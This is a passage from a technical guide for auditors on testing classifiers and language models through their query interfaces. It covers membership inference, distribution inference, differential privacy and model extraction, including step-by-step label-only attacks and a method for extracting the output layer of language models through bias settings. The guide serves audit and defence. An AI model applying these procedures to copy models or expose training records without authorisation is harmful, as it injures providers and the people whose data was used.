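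These classifiers had small training sets and were badly overfitted, meaning they were much more accurate on training data than on new data. CIFAR-100 had the largest training set, with 30,000 images. The tests became less accurate as the training set grew, so an auditor shouldn't expect 88% accuracy on a commercial classifier with millions of training images.

Reducing overfitting doesn't always reduce the leak. Developers often train on shifted copies of each image to improve accuracy on new images. In one experiment, this raised that accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made the boundary test less accurate, as expected. But the test with shifted copies became more accurate, because the classifier had also learned the shifted versions of its training images. An auditor should therefore test with the kinds of alteration that developers commonly use in training.

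### Why average accuracy misleads

All the results so far are averages over equal numbers of members and non-members. They don't show how far anyone could trust the test's verdict on a particular person. Suppose two tests each check 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Share of flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
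| Test B | 100 | 1 | 55% | 99% |

Test B is less accurate than Test A, but it is a much greater threat to the 100 members it finds, because someone could confidently claim that each was in the training data. The errors-only test is more like Test A, because if the classifier is 70% accurate on new data, the test wrongly flags 70% of non-members.

Researchers now often report the true positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a low false positive rate (the share of non-members flagged), such as 0.1%. At that rate, random guessing would flag 0.1% of members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) proposed this measure because a claim about an individual record is only defensible if false positives are rare. *DIME* (2026), which studies image generators, gives the same reason for using it.

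### Recent results at low false positive rates

Boundary distance does badly by this measure because images differ so much. An ordinary picture of a dog may be far from the boundary whether or not the classifier trained on it, and an unusual one may be close even if the classifier did. Newer tests therefore compare each record's result with the result expected if that record were not in the training data.

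Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, do this with a single query:

1. Train a group of local models on similar data that doesn't include the record.
2. Use some of these models to alter the image so that a classifier would get it wrong.
3. Increase the alteration in small steps until the other local models give the true label a very low probability, such as 0.01.
4. Send the altered image to the service. If the service still returns the right label, call the record a member.

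The alteration is just large enough to fool models that never trained on the image, so a classifier that resists it probably trained on the image. A lower probability limit in step 3 requires a larger alteration and produces fewer false positives.

On a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-100 images, the test identified 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The best of five earlier label-only tests identified 0.3%, although some of them used about 6,000 queries per record. At a false positive rate of 1%, the figures were 18.9% and 2.7%.

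The 0.1% rate is imprecise because it reflects a single false positive among the 1,000 non-members that Peng and colleagues used. The true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. That is still low compared with the share of members found, so the advantage over the earlier tests is probably real.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, measure boundary distance in one fixed direction. Their test, DHAttack, blends the image with a plain white one in 10 to 50 equal steps and records the step at which the service's label changes. It then repeats this on 256 shadow models that never trained on the image. If the label changes much later on the service than on the shadow models, the image was probably in the service's training data. The tester also needs 20,000 queries at the start to label the shadow models' training data.

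The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with the best of five earlier label-only tests for comparison. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is an average measure on which guessing scores 0.5:

| Classifier | Queries per record | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Best earlier test | AUC | Best earlier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30 | 1.56% | 0.34% | 0.719 | 0.730 |
| ResNet-56 | 50 | 2.58% | 0.18% | 0.752 | 0.717 |
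| MobileNetV2 | 50 | 2.93% | 0.18% | 0.750 | 0.702 |

For VGG-16, DHAttack has a slightly lower AUC than the best earlier test but finds nearly five times as many members at the low false positive rate. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports a different figure for MobileNetV2 (4.00%) in another experiment on the same dataset.

DHAttack also depends on overfitting. The classifiers in the table were 24 to 33 points more accurate on training data than on new data. On two traffic-sign classifiers with gaps of 8 and 7 points, the attack found only 0.68% and 0.16% of members, and the second result is barely better than guessing.

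Li and colleagues didn't compare their test with the one by Peng and colleagues, and the two papers use different networks and training sets, so the 6.7% and 2.93% don't show which test is better. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses a test inspired by DHAttack to represent what labels alone can reveal.

*LoMime* (2026) reduces queries by copying the classifier from its labels, then testing the copy. On datasets including Purchase, Location and Texas, making the copy took about as many queries as testing 1% of the training records directly. Membership accuracy on the copy was within about 1% of that on the original. This average doesn't show whether the copy would support confident claims about individuals.

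Label-only tests do worse on the data used to pre-train large language models. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), existing label-only tests mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, though they reached about 0.7 on one group of tests. Tests that used the models' scores reached up to 0.83. An auditor who gets a result near 0.5 from a text-only interface therefore learns little about what the model would leak if it also returned scores.

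### Running a membership test

To measure how many members a test finds, the auditor needs records known to be members. The provider can supply a random sample of its training data and a held-out sample from the same source. The two samples have to be alike. If the members are photos from 2023 and the non-members are from 2026, a test could separate them by camera quality and appear to detect membership.

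An auditor can estimate the false positive rate without the provider's help by testing records created after the model's release, which can't be members of the training data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 non-members and find no false positives.

The auditor also has to set the threshold before looking at the results. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) studies a score-based test that compares each record with many shadow models. The paper takes its thresholds from the shadow models, since a real attacker wouldn't know which of the service's records were members. These thresholds were unstable at very low false positive rates, so an auditor should also report results at a higher rate, such as 1%.

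Using too few shadow models can hide a leak, so finding none with only a few models is weak evidence of privacy. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) cites work in which the same score-based test fell almost to the level of guessing with only two shadow models.

The local models should also resemble the service. Peng and colleagues ran their test on an adversarially trained classifier, using local models without that training. The test flagged 95.6% of members but also 52.7% of non-members, because the classifier resisted the alterations whether or not it had been trained on the image. When the local models were adversarially trained too, the test flagged 15.7% of members and 0.7% of non-members. An auditor who has found that a service is hard to attack should therefore use adversarially trained local models for this test.

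The report should also state what share of the records that someone might check are members. Suppose a test flags 6.7% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half the records checked are members, about 99% of the flagged records will be members, but if only 1 in 100 is a member, about 40% will be. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that even odds can be realistic, for example when an attacker knows that a person took part in one of two medical studies but not which one.

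### Properties of the training population

A classifier can also reveal facts about its training data as a whole, such as the share of women. Researchers call inferring such facts "distribution inference". A provider might want to keep these facts secret, but an auditor could use the method to check the provider's claim that its training data were balanced.

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, compare two possible populations at a time, for example one with 50% women and one with 20%. They train 50 local models on samples from each population, send the same inputs to the service and to the local models, and check which group's predictions are closer to the service's. Their measure of closeness for one input is the KL divergence:

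$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is a local model's probability for class $j$ and $q_j$ is the service's. A smaller $D$ means closer predictions. If the service returns only a label, the formula fails because the other classes have $q_j = 0$. Suri and colleagues avoid this by treating a label in a two-class task as probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. A local model that gives the returned label 0.9 has a divergence of 0.14, and one that gives it 0.2 has a divergence of 3.19.

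They also tried sending ten noisy copies of each input and averaging the labels. The table shows how often each version picked the right population, averaged over a range of comparisons. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Training data | Property | Scores | One label | Ten noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Share of women | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.5% |
| Celebrity photos | Share of women | 85.3% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
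| Hand X-rays | Share in an age group | 99.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

Removing the scores lowers the result by 3.5 to 7.5 points, and the noisy copies recover some of the loss. To compare the leaks on a common scale, Suri and colleagues calculate how many training records someone would have to see to tell the two populations apart equally well. For the census task, the scores reveal about as much as 4.2 records, and the labels about as much as 3.3. For the X-rays, the equivalents are 22.6 and 12.7 records. Most of these leaks are therefore small, even when the percentages look high.

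The design of the local models can matter more than the scores. On the census task, where the service was a small neural network, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 56.6% when the local models were linear, even with scores. An auditor who doesn't know the provider's design should try several designs. Failure to tell two populations apart doesn't show that the provider's claim is true.

### Reconstructing a typical input

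Model inversion means trying to reconstruct what an input of a given class looks like. For a class such as "beagle" this is harmless, but in a face recognition system each class may be one person, so the result could be a recognizable face.

When the classifier returns scores, the search changes an image step by step to raise the probability of the chosen class. When it returns only labels, the search can submit noisy copies of each image, as the rank-based adversarial attack does, and move toward images for which a larger share of the copies get the class's label. Searching over individual pixels tends to produce meaningless patterns that the classifier still assigns to the class, so searching among images from a generator that produces realistic faces works better.

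There is less evidence here than for membership on how well labels can replace scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker already has the records to test, and leave open how to find such records efficiently from labels alone when each has many features.

If an auditor tries model inversion, other people should judge the results by matching each reconstructed face to one of several photos, because the generator can produce a convincing face that looks nothing like the person. Even a good match doesn't prove that any particular photo was in the training data.

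### Adding noise before releasing the label

Providers can protect training records by adding randomness to each reply, an approach known as private prediction. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, test four systems of this kind. The best known, PATE, works like this:

1. Split the training data at random into, say, 250 parts, and train a separate model on each.
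2. For each query, count how many models vote for each label.
3. Add a random number to each count, and return the label with the highest total.

Each record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 150 models vote "benign" and 100 vote "malignant", and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40. The service then returns "benign" 81.2% of the time. If removing one record switches a vote to "malignant", this falls to 80.2%. A single reply reveals almost nothing about that record, but an auditor who repeats the same query about 10,000 times can begin to distinguish the difference from chance.

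Chadha and colleagues measure the remaining leakage by simulating each system with and without one record and checking how well an attacker could tell the two apart. They needed about 100 million simulated runs per query because each reply reveals so little. The leakage was largest when the attacker could choose the queries, which in these experiments meant repeating the same one. It was much smaller with ordinary queries, and negligible for PATE.

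The leak also depended on how easily one record could change a vote. In PromptPATE, each voter is a language model whose prompt contains a single training example, so swapping that example can change the vote every time. PATE splits its training data among the voters at random, which makes the effect of one record less predictable, and PATE leaked the least of the three systems with this voting design.

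A provider can limit the damage from repeated queries by saving its first reply to each input and reusing it. An attacker could try to get around this by changing one pixel each time, so an auditor should test slightly altered copies as well as exact repeats. An outside auditor can't reproduce the full test, which requires control of the training data.

### What differential privacy bounds

These systems aim for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the output. Take two training sets, $S$ and $S'$, that differ in one record. A procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs $O$,

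$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Let $O$ be all the outputs for which a membership test flags the record. The left side is then the test's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate, so

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

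If $\delta$ is negligible, no membership test can do better than this at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible share of members found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | Almost 100% |

Returning only top-n labels or rankings does not guarantee a limit on leakage about the training data, because an attacker can send more queries and later attacks may make better use of them. If the provider trains the classifier with differential privacy, the guaranteed limit covers anything computed from the model, including full probability vectors and any number of replies. In private prediction, the limit covers only the replies, and $\varepsilon$ grows with each new query, so the provider has to restrict how many it answers.

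An auditor can use the inequality to refute a provider's claimed $\varepsilon$, although a test that finds no leakage doesn't confirm the claim. Suppose a test flags 67 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members. Allowing for chance, the true positive rate is at least about 5.2% and the false positive rate is at most about 0.56%. The ratio is 9.3, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 9.3 \approx 2.2$, and a claim of $\varepsilon = 1$ is probably false. This calculation treats the records as independent, which isn't quite true when they all come from one training run.

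Differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training with it reduced membership inference, but matching the accuracy of an undefended model required an $\varepsilon$ above 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. The trade-off was much better when they started from a model already trained on other, non-private data. An auditor should therefore ask for the value of $\varepsilon$, not just whether the model is differentially private.

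The auditor should also ask what counts as one record. If each photo is a record and one person appears in 50 photos, the limit for that person can be as weak as $50\varepsilon$. Differential privacy isn't designed to hide facts about the whole population. Suri and colleagues found that defenses based on noise, including differentially private training, did little against distribution inference. Resampling the training data to change its mix worked much better, but the provider had to know in advance which property to hide.

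## Testing how well the model can be copied

Researchers use the term "model extraction" for two ways of copying a classifier through its interface. One is to train a substitute, a separate model that gives the same labels on most inputs. The other is to recover the original's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. An auditor should test for them separately, because anyone who can send queries can try to train a substitute, while recovering parameters from labels has so far succeeded only on small networks.

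### Agreement and accuracy

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two goals for a copy. Accuracy means performing as well as the original on some task, and fidelity means giving the same output for every input. If the service returns only labels, the auditor can estimate fidelity as agreement on $N$ test inputs:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,[\text{the copy and the service give input } i \text{ the same label}]$$

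Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images may agree on only 80% of them if they never get the same image wrong. A competitor might be happy with such a copy, but it would be a poor guide to the service's mistakes.

The auditor needs to compare the copy's agreement with the service against a baseline, which is the agreement that a model reaches without the service's replies. Two digit classifiers that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of images, even if neither developer has seen the other's model, so high agreement alone doesn't prove that copying worked.

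### Training a substitute

The usual method has three steps:

1. Collect inputs and send them to the service.
2. Train a local model to reproduce the replies.
3. Measure agreement on inputs that the local model has not seen.

In step 2, the local model adjusts its probabilities $q_j$ to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln q_j$$

where $p_j$ is the service's probability for class $j$. If the service returns only a label, the tester sets $p_j$ to 1 for that label and 0 for the rest. In the earlier example, the full vector gives "beagle" 0.62 and "English foxhound" 0.17, so the substitute learns that the dog looks somewhat like a foxhound. The label alone teaches it to treat the same photo as a certain beagle. Top-5 scores lose very little here, because the other 995 classes share only 0.04 and the tester can spread that evenly. With five ordered labels and no scores, the tester can still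 train the substitute to rank those classes in the same order.

Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy and colleagues published in 2019, is a well-known version of this method. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), it assumes the tester knows nothing about the service's training data, its design or even what its classes mean. The tester sends images from ImageNet and trains a publicly available network on the replies. That setting assumes the service returns the complete probability vector, so success there is weak evidence that a service returning one label can be copied.

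A truncation experiment measures how much a shorter reply hinders the copier. The tester saves the full score vectors, cuts them down to the top five scores, the top five labels or the top label, and trains a substitute on each version. The shorter versions need no extra queries. Comparing the substitutes on the same test images isolates the effect of the reply format. An auditor who receives only labels can run the experiment on a similar local classifier, or ask the provider for full vectors on one set of images.

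A tester may have no suitable images to send. Sanyal and colleagues (2022) studied data-free copying from top-1 labels, where a generator supplies the inputs. The generator is hard to train from labels because a small change to an image usually leaves the label the same, so the tester can't tell which images would be more informative. The tester can use the substitute's gradients to guide the generator instead, but they are only as good as the substitute is at that stage.

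### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

For some models, the tester can calculate the parameters directly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr et al. (2016) copied logistic regression models, neural networks and decision trees with near-perfect fidelity. They demonstrated their attacks on the online services of BigML and Amazon, which returned confidence values with their labels.

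Logistic regression shows why the values help so much. Rearranging the earlier formula for the model's probability $s$ gives

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = w\cdot x + c$$

With 20 features there are 21 unknowns, the 20 weights in $w$ and the constant $c$. Each query gives one linear equation, so 21 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

Without scores, the tester can look for points on the decision boundary, where $w \cdot x + c = 0$. Twenty such points determine the boundary. Binary search finds each one to within a millionth of the starting interval in about 20 queries, for a total of about 400. The copy returns the same labels as the original, apart from tiny errors at the boundary, but its confidences could be far off because the overall scale of $w$ and $c$ is still unknown.

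In a decision tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, which determines the reply. Two inputs with the same label but confidences of 0.83 and 0.91 must have reached different endpoints. The tester can use this difference to map the tree, but couldn't see it from the labels alone.

Tramèr and his colleagues also found that omitting confidence values still allows potentially harmful copying. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that their label-only attacks needed up to 100 times more queries than equation-solving attacks. That increase can usefully slow the copying of a large model, but copying the 20-feature example would still take only about 2,100 queries at most.

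### How bends in the boundary reveal weights

Neural networks have many more parameters, but it helps if they use ReLU, because their decision boundaries are then made of flat pieces. A ReLU neuron calculates $w \cdot x + c$ and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary usually bends where it crosses a line at which a neuron switches.

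Suppose an input has only two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a tester finds that the boundary bends at (1, 0) and (1, 5). If the same neuron in the first layer caused both bends, it must switch along the line $x_1 = 1$. Its weight on $x_2$ is therefore 0, and its constant is the negative of its weight on $x_1$.

For larger inputs, the tester measures the direction perpendicular to the boundary on each side of the bend. Let $g$ be a vector in this direction where the neuron is off. Where the neuron is on, the perpendicular vector is $g + aw$ for some number $a$. The tester can learn the directions of both vectors from labels, but not their lengths, so one bend shows only that $w$ is some combination of the two. A second bend from the same neuron gives another pair of directions. Normally, only the direction of $w$ is a combination of the first pair and also of the second.

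Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, turn this into an attack on a whole network:

1. Find a point on the decision boundary, and follow the boundary until it bends.
2. Collect many bends, and group the ones that come from the same neuron.
3. Calculate each neuron's weights up to an unknown factor.
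4. Work out the sign of that factor, which decides on which side of its line the neuron is active.
5. Treat the recovered layer as known, and repeat the process for the next one.

The size of the factor doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can make up for it.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of queries and computing steps needed grows polynomially with the size of the network, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. They report extracting all 935,370 parameters of a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 832 neurons in four hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The best earlier label-only attack had to try every combination of signs, so each added neuron doubled the work, and it was tested on at most four neurons.

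That result is weaker evidence of a practical threat than it sounds. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the sign-recovery experiments on trained networks used internal access, which let the program calculate the boundary's direction exactly and detect when neurons switched. The reported time also excluded the grouping in step 2, which would have taken weeks if done naively, by the original paper's estimate. A later version included an attack without internal access, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

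### The dispute over the cost

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that the attack assumes every important neuron switches on and off often enough for the tester to find its bends. The tester can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it never affects the output. But a neuron that is always on affects every later layer without causing a bend of its own, and leaving it out produces errors that stop the attack.

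Neurons that are almost always on are also a problem. If one switches off for only one random input in a billion, a tester using random inputs will need about a billion of them to see it happen once. In experiments on trained networks, the number of queries needed to make certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth. The original method cannot recover a neuron that never switches, however many queries the tester makes.

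The same paper offers a partial remedy called cross-layer extraction. An always-on neuron passes on its sum unchanged, so its weights merge with those of the next layer. The tester can recover the merged weights from the bends caused by the next layer's neurons, then build a copy without knowing the original weights. The copy matches the original's labels as long as the neuron stays on.

How much the objection matters depends on how common such neurons are. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues considered them rare, and the 2026 experiments by Ito and colleagues found none that were always on in four small trained networks. Still, the objection shows that the polynomial bound doesn't hold for every network. For an auditor, though, the number of queries matters more than how fast it grows, and that number is very large even for small networks.

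### Results from August and September 2026

Ito and colleagues ran the complete attack using only labels in September 2026, on networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). Their new method for finding signs reuses bends the tester has already collected, so it needs no extra queries. In a separate test on a wider network with accurate weights, it found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per neuron, while the older method needed 100 to 1,000.

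| Dataset | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The attack recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of inputs. After finding the bends, it calculated the weights and signs in two to five minutes for the four-layer networks. For the six-layer networks, the weights alone took 47 to 66 minutes. The attack used almost all its queries to find bends, at roughly 265,000 per bend. The six-layer networks have only 4% more parameters, but the researchers collected 20 times as many bends for them.

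The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of random noise. They are good evidence that the copies match over a wide range of inputs, but agreement on real pictures of digits or clothes could be higher or lower.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the slow grouping step. When two bends come from the same neuron, their four boundary directions share a common combination, and the paper's faster method checks for this directly. A second method estimates the neuron's weights from each bend and groups similar estimates. With 2,000 bends, this took about a minute, while the earlier method took 847 hours.

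Their August 2026 experiments recovered parts of larger networks from labels:

| Target | Part recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 64 neurons | First layer, without signs | 21 million | 3 minutes |
| | Second layer, without signs | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| | 26 of 64 neurons in the third layer, without signs | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours |
| LeNet-5 | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |

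A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it has few parameters for its size. The two convolutional layers in LeNet-5 have about 2,600 parameters in total. Chen and colleagues also worked on a network with the same design as the 935,370-parameter one. They recovered the weights of its first layer and of 238 of the 256 neurons in its second, but they used internal access to find the bends. They estimate that the older grouping method would have taken 94 years for the first layer alone.

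### How far these networks are from deployed ones

ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, almost 2,000 times as many as the networks that Ito and colleagues copied completely. Even the cheapest of those four attacks would cost about $13 million at Clarifai's quoted price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, and it would take two months at 1,000 queries a second.

The attacks also assume that the tester can send any numbers as input, with high precision, and that the service calculates precisely too. An ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per value, within a fixed range, so the tester can't locate a bend to a millionth of a unit. Many current image classifiers also use designs other than plain ReLU layers, such as the transformers in CLIP. The results are therefore more worrying for a small network that accepts a table of decimal numbers than for a photo service.

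Hiding a network's design gives less protection than it might seem to. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovered the design of small convolutional networks exactly, from either labels or raw scores. A neuron that takes input from a 5 by 5 patch of the image has weights of zero everywhere else, so the recovered weights show the size of the patch. The distances between patches show how far the patch moves at each step. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovered the number and width of layers in ordinary ReLU networks, but it needed raw scores.

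A successful attack still wouldn't reveal calibration, because a tester who works from labels can't recover the temperature.

### The output layer of language models

Language models are far too large for these attacks, but some of their interfaces have revealed part of the model. The last layer turns $h$ internal numbers, where $h$ is the hidden dimension, into one score for each of the $K$ tokens. In most models $h$ is much smaller than $K$, so the scores can't all vary independently.

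Suppose $h = 2$ and $K = 5$. Once a tester has two sufficiently different lists of five scores, every later list is a combination of those two. For a real model, the tester collects lists from different prompts until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is $h$. Because of rounding, the tester has to look for a sharp drop in how much each new list adds. The same lists reveal the last layer's weights, up to an unknown $h$ by $h$ transformation.

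Carlini and colleagues used this on OpenAI models in early 2024, with OpenAI's permission. Recovering the hidden dimension cost about 1 dollar for ada (1,024) and 2 dollars for babbage (2,048), and recovering the whole output layer cost 4 and 12 dollars. They also found the dimension of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting those two models' output layers would cost 2,000 and 8,000 dollars, but did not do it.

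Finlayson and colleagues independently applied the same idea to gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guess that the true dimension is 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty replies can only make the estimate too high. They also suggest that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, as most known models of that width do. This estimate is much less certain, because gpt-3.5-turbo may differ from those models.

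An image classifier can leak its hidden dimension in the same way if it returns full probability vectors and has more classes than internal features. ResNet-18 passes 512 numbers to its last layer, so 1,000-class vectors would reveal that dimension. ResNet-50 passes 2,048, more than the number of classes, so its vectors wouldn't. A service that returns only labels and has no bias setting doesn't give the tester the scores this method needs.

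An auditor can also use the method to check whether a provider has changed its model. Finlayson and colleagues show that the set of possible score lists works as a signature. If a prompt gets new scores but the signature stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new signature means the last layer has changed. The same test can show that a service is running someone else's open model, though slight retraining could hide this.

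OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped letting customers request log-probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts, which would have made the attack cheaper. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack is about ten times cheaper with both a bias setting and log-probabilities than with the bias alone, so they suggest that providers could allow only one at a time. Milder limits may not be enough, because they show that scores leak even if the service returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1. If a token has a probability of 0.05, lowering its score by 1 raises a top token at 0.62 to about 0.64, and the size of that rise reveals the 0.05.

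They also suggest disguising the dimension. In one demonstration, extra random numbers made a model with 768 dimensions look as if it had 1,024. An auditor should therefore treat a measured hidden dimension as only the apparent one unless the provider confirms it.

### What shorter replies cost the copier

The table puts the logistic regression example next to results for LeNet-5 and for language models with a bias setting:

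| Target | Reply | Queries | Closeness of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features | Probability | 21 | Same labels and probabilities |
| | Top-1 label | About 400 | Same labels, unknown confidence |
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers | All raw scores | 164 million | Largest error in a parameter $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| | Top-1 label | 2.1 billion | Largest error in a parameter $1 \times 10^{-11}$ |
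| One token's score in a language model | Top-5 log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| | Top-1 log-probability | 1 | 6.1 bits |
| | Top-1 label | 3.7 | 18 bits |

Without scores, copying is still possible but takes roughly 13 to 19 times as many queries in these cases. The results aren't always less precise, partly because the methods differ. The LeNet-5 results come from two separate attacks, and the one-label method for language models is more numerically stable than the one that uses a single log-probability. These ratios don't apply to a substitute for a large image classifier, and the auditor has to measure how closely such a substitute agrees with the original.

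### Measuring the risk with a fixed budget

The auditor should first set a query budget that a real copier could afford. At Clarifai's quoted price, 100,000 queries cost $240, though the service's rate limits may set a lower maximum. Replies from earlier parts of the audit can count toward the budget, provided the auditor keeps the test images separate.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses separate parts of each dataset to train the original model (60%), train the copy (20%) and test the copy (20%). An outside auditor doesn't control the original's training data but can still keep the copy's training and test sets separate and remove duplicates between them.

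The auditor then trains substitutes on increasing numbers of replies. For the baseline, the auditor trains the same network on the same images, using their true labels instead of the service's. Suppose the results are:

| Queries | Agreement, trained on the service's labels | Agreement, trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 76% |

With 1,000 queries, the service's replies barely help. With 100,000, they raise agreement from 76% to 90%, which removes more than half of the disagreements. If agreement is still rising when the query budget runs out, a copier with a larger budget would probably do better. With 2,000 test images, the 90% figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Results can also vary between training runs, so the auditor should repeat the training with different random starting weights and report the range.

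Agreement on the service's mistakes is especially informative. Suppose the service is 92% accurate, and the copy agrees with it on 94% of the images the service gets right and 44% of those it gets wrong. Overall agreement is then 90%. A model trained on true labels might match only 15% of the mistakes. The difference between 44% and 15% is strong evidence that the copy learned the service's behavior and not just the task. But 8% of 2,000 images is 160 mistakes, so the margin of error on the 44% is nearly 8 points.

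The choice of images matters as much as their number. The auditor should try at least one set that resembles customers' images and one general set, such as ImageNet, because a copier may not have images like the customers'. A copier can also choose new queries based on earlier replies, for example by sending images on which the substitute is unsure. If the auditor uses only random images, the result probably underestimates how well a copier could do with the same number of queries.

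As with adversarial attacks, a failed attempt doesn't prove that copying is impossible, so the auditor should run the same procedure on a local classifier of similar size and accuracy. If the local classifier's substitute agrees with it on 90% of inputs, but the service's substitute reaches only 65%, the service is probably harder to copy.

To assess the risk of parameter recovery, an auditor usually only needs to check whether the service accepts high-precision decimal inputs, whether it uses a small ReLU network, and whether it offers a bias setting or log-probabilities. For a photo service that accepts only image files and returns one label, a budget of 100,000 queries is about 50,000 times too small for even the most query-efficient complete attack of 2026. Recovering a logistic regression model with 20 features would take less than 1% of that budget.

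## Agreeing on access and reporting the result

Most of the tests so far are designed for an auditor who gets the same replies as a paying customer. A provider can offer an auditor more, and researchers disagree about how much an audit needs.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries miss too much. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so rare failures go unnoticed. Auditors also can't separately study the parts of a system, such as a filter and the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the replies to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. When auditors do find a failure through queries, they learn little about its cause. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the model's parameters and gradients (white-box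 access), along with documents about its data and development.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor needs at least query access to the finished model, because the same training data or procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Query access also protects trade secrets, and the same test can work on many model designs. Wider access could harm a company's competitive position or help attackers. But Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, so the dispute over access is mostly about how often an auditor needs more.

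The two papers also classify output formats differently. Casper and colleagues count probabilities as "grey-box" access, a level above queries alone. Cen and Alur count a hiring tool's ratings of applicants as black-box output, but they treat the probabilities behind a final answer as a stronger form of access. In a contract, "black-box access" could therefore mean a score or only a label, so the contract should specify the output format.

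How much the objections matter depends on the test. An auditor counting errors gains nothing from seeing the parameters. Checking calibration requires scores, but not parameters. Gradients make the search for adversarial attacks much more efficient, and Casper and colleagues point out that many query-based attacks only estimate what an insider could calculate directly. Access to gradients matters most for classifiers that resist label-only attacks, which an ordinary ResNet-50 does not.

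Cen and Alur's argument for standard tests also has a weakness here because, as they note, a test carries over to a new model only if the types of input and output stay the same. A provider that replaces five scores with one label can prevent auditors from running the calibration test without changing the model.

### Who has to prove what

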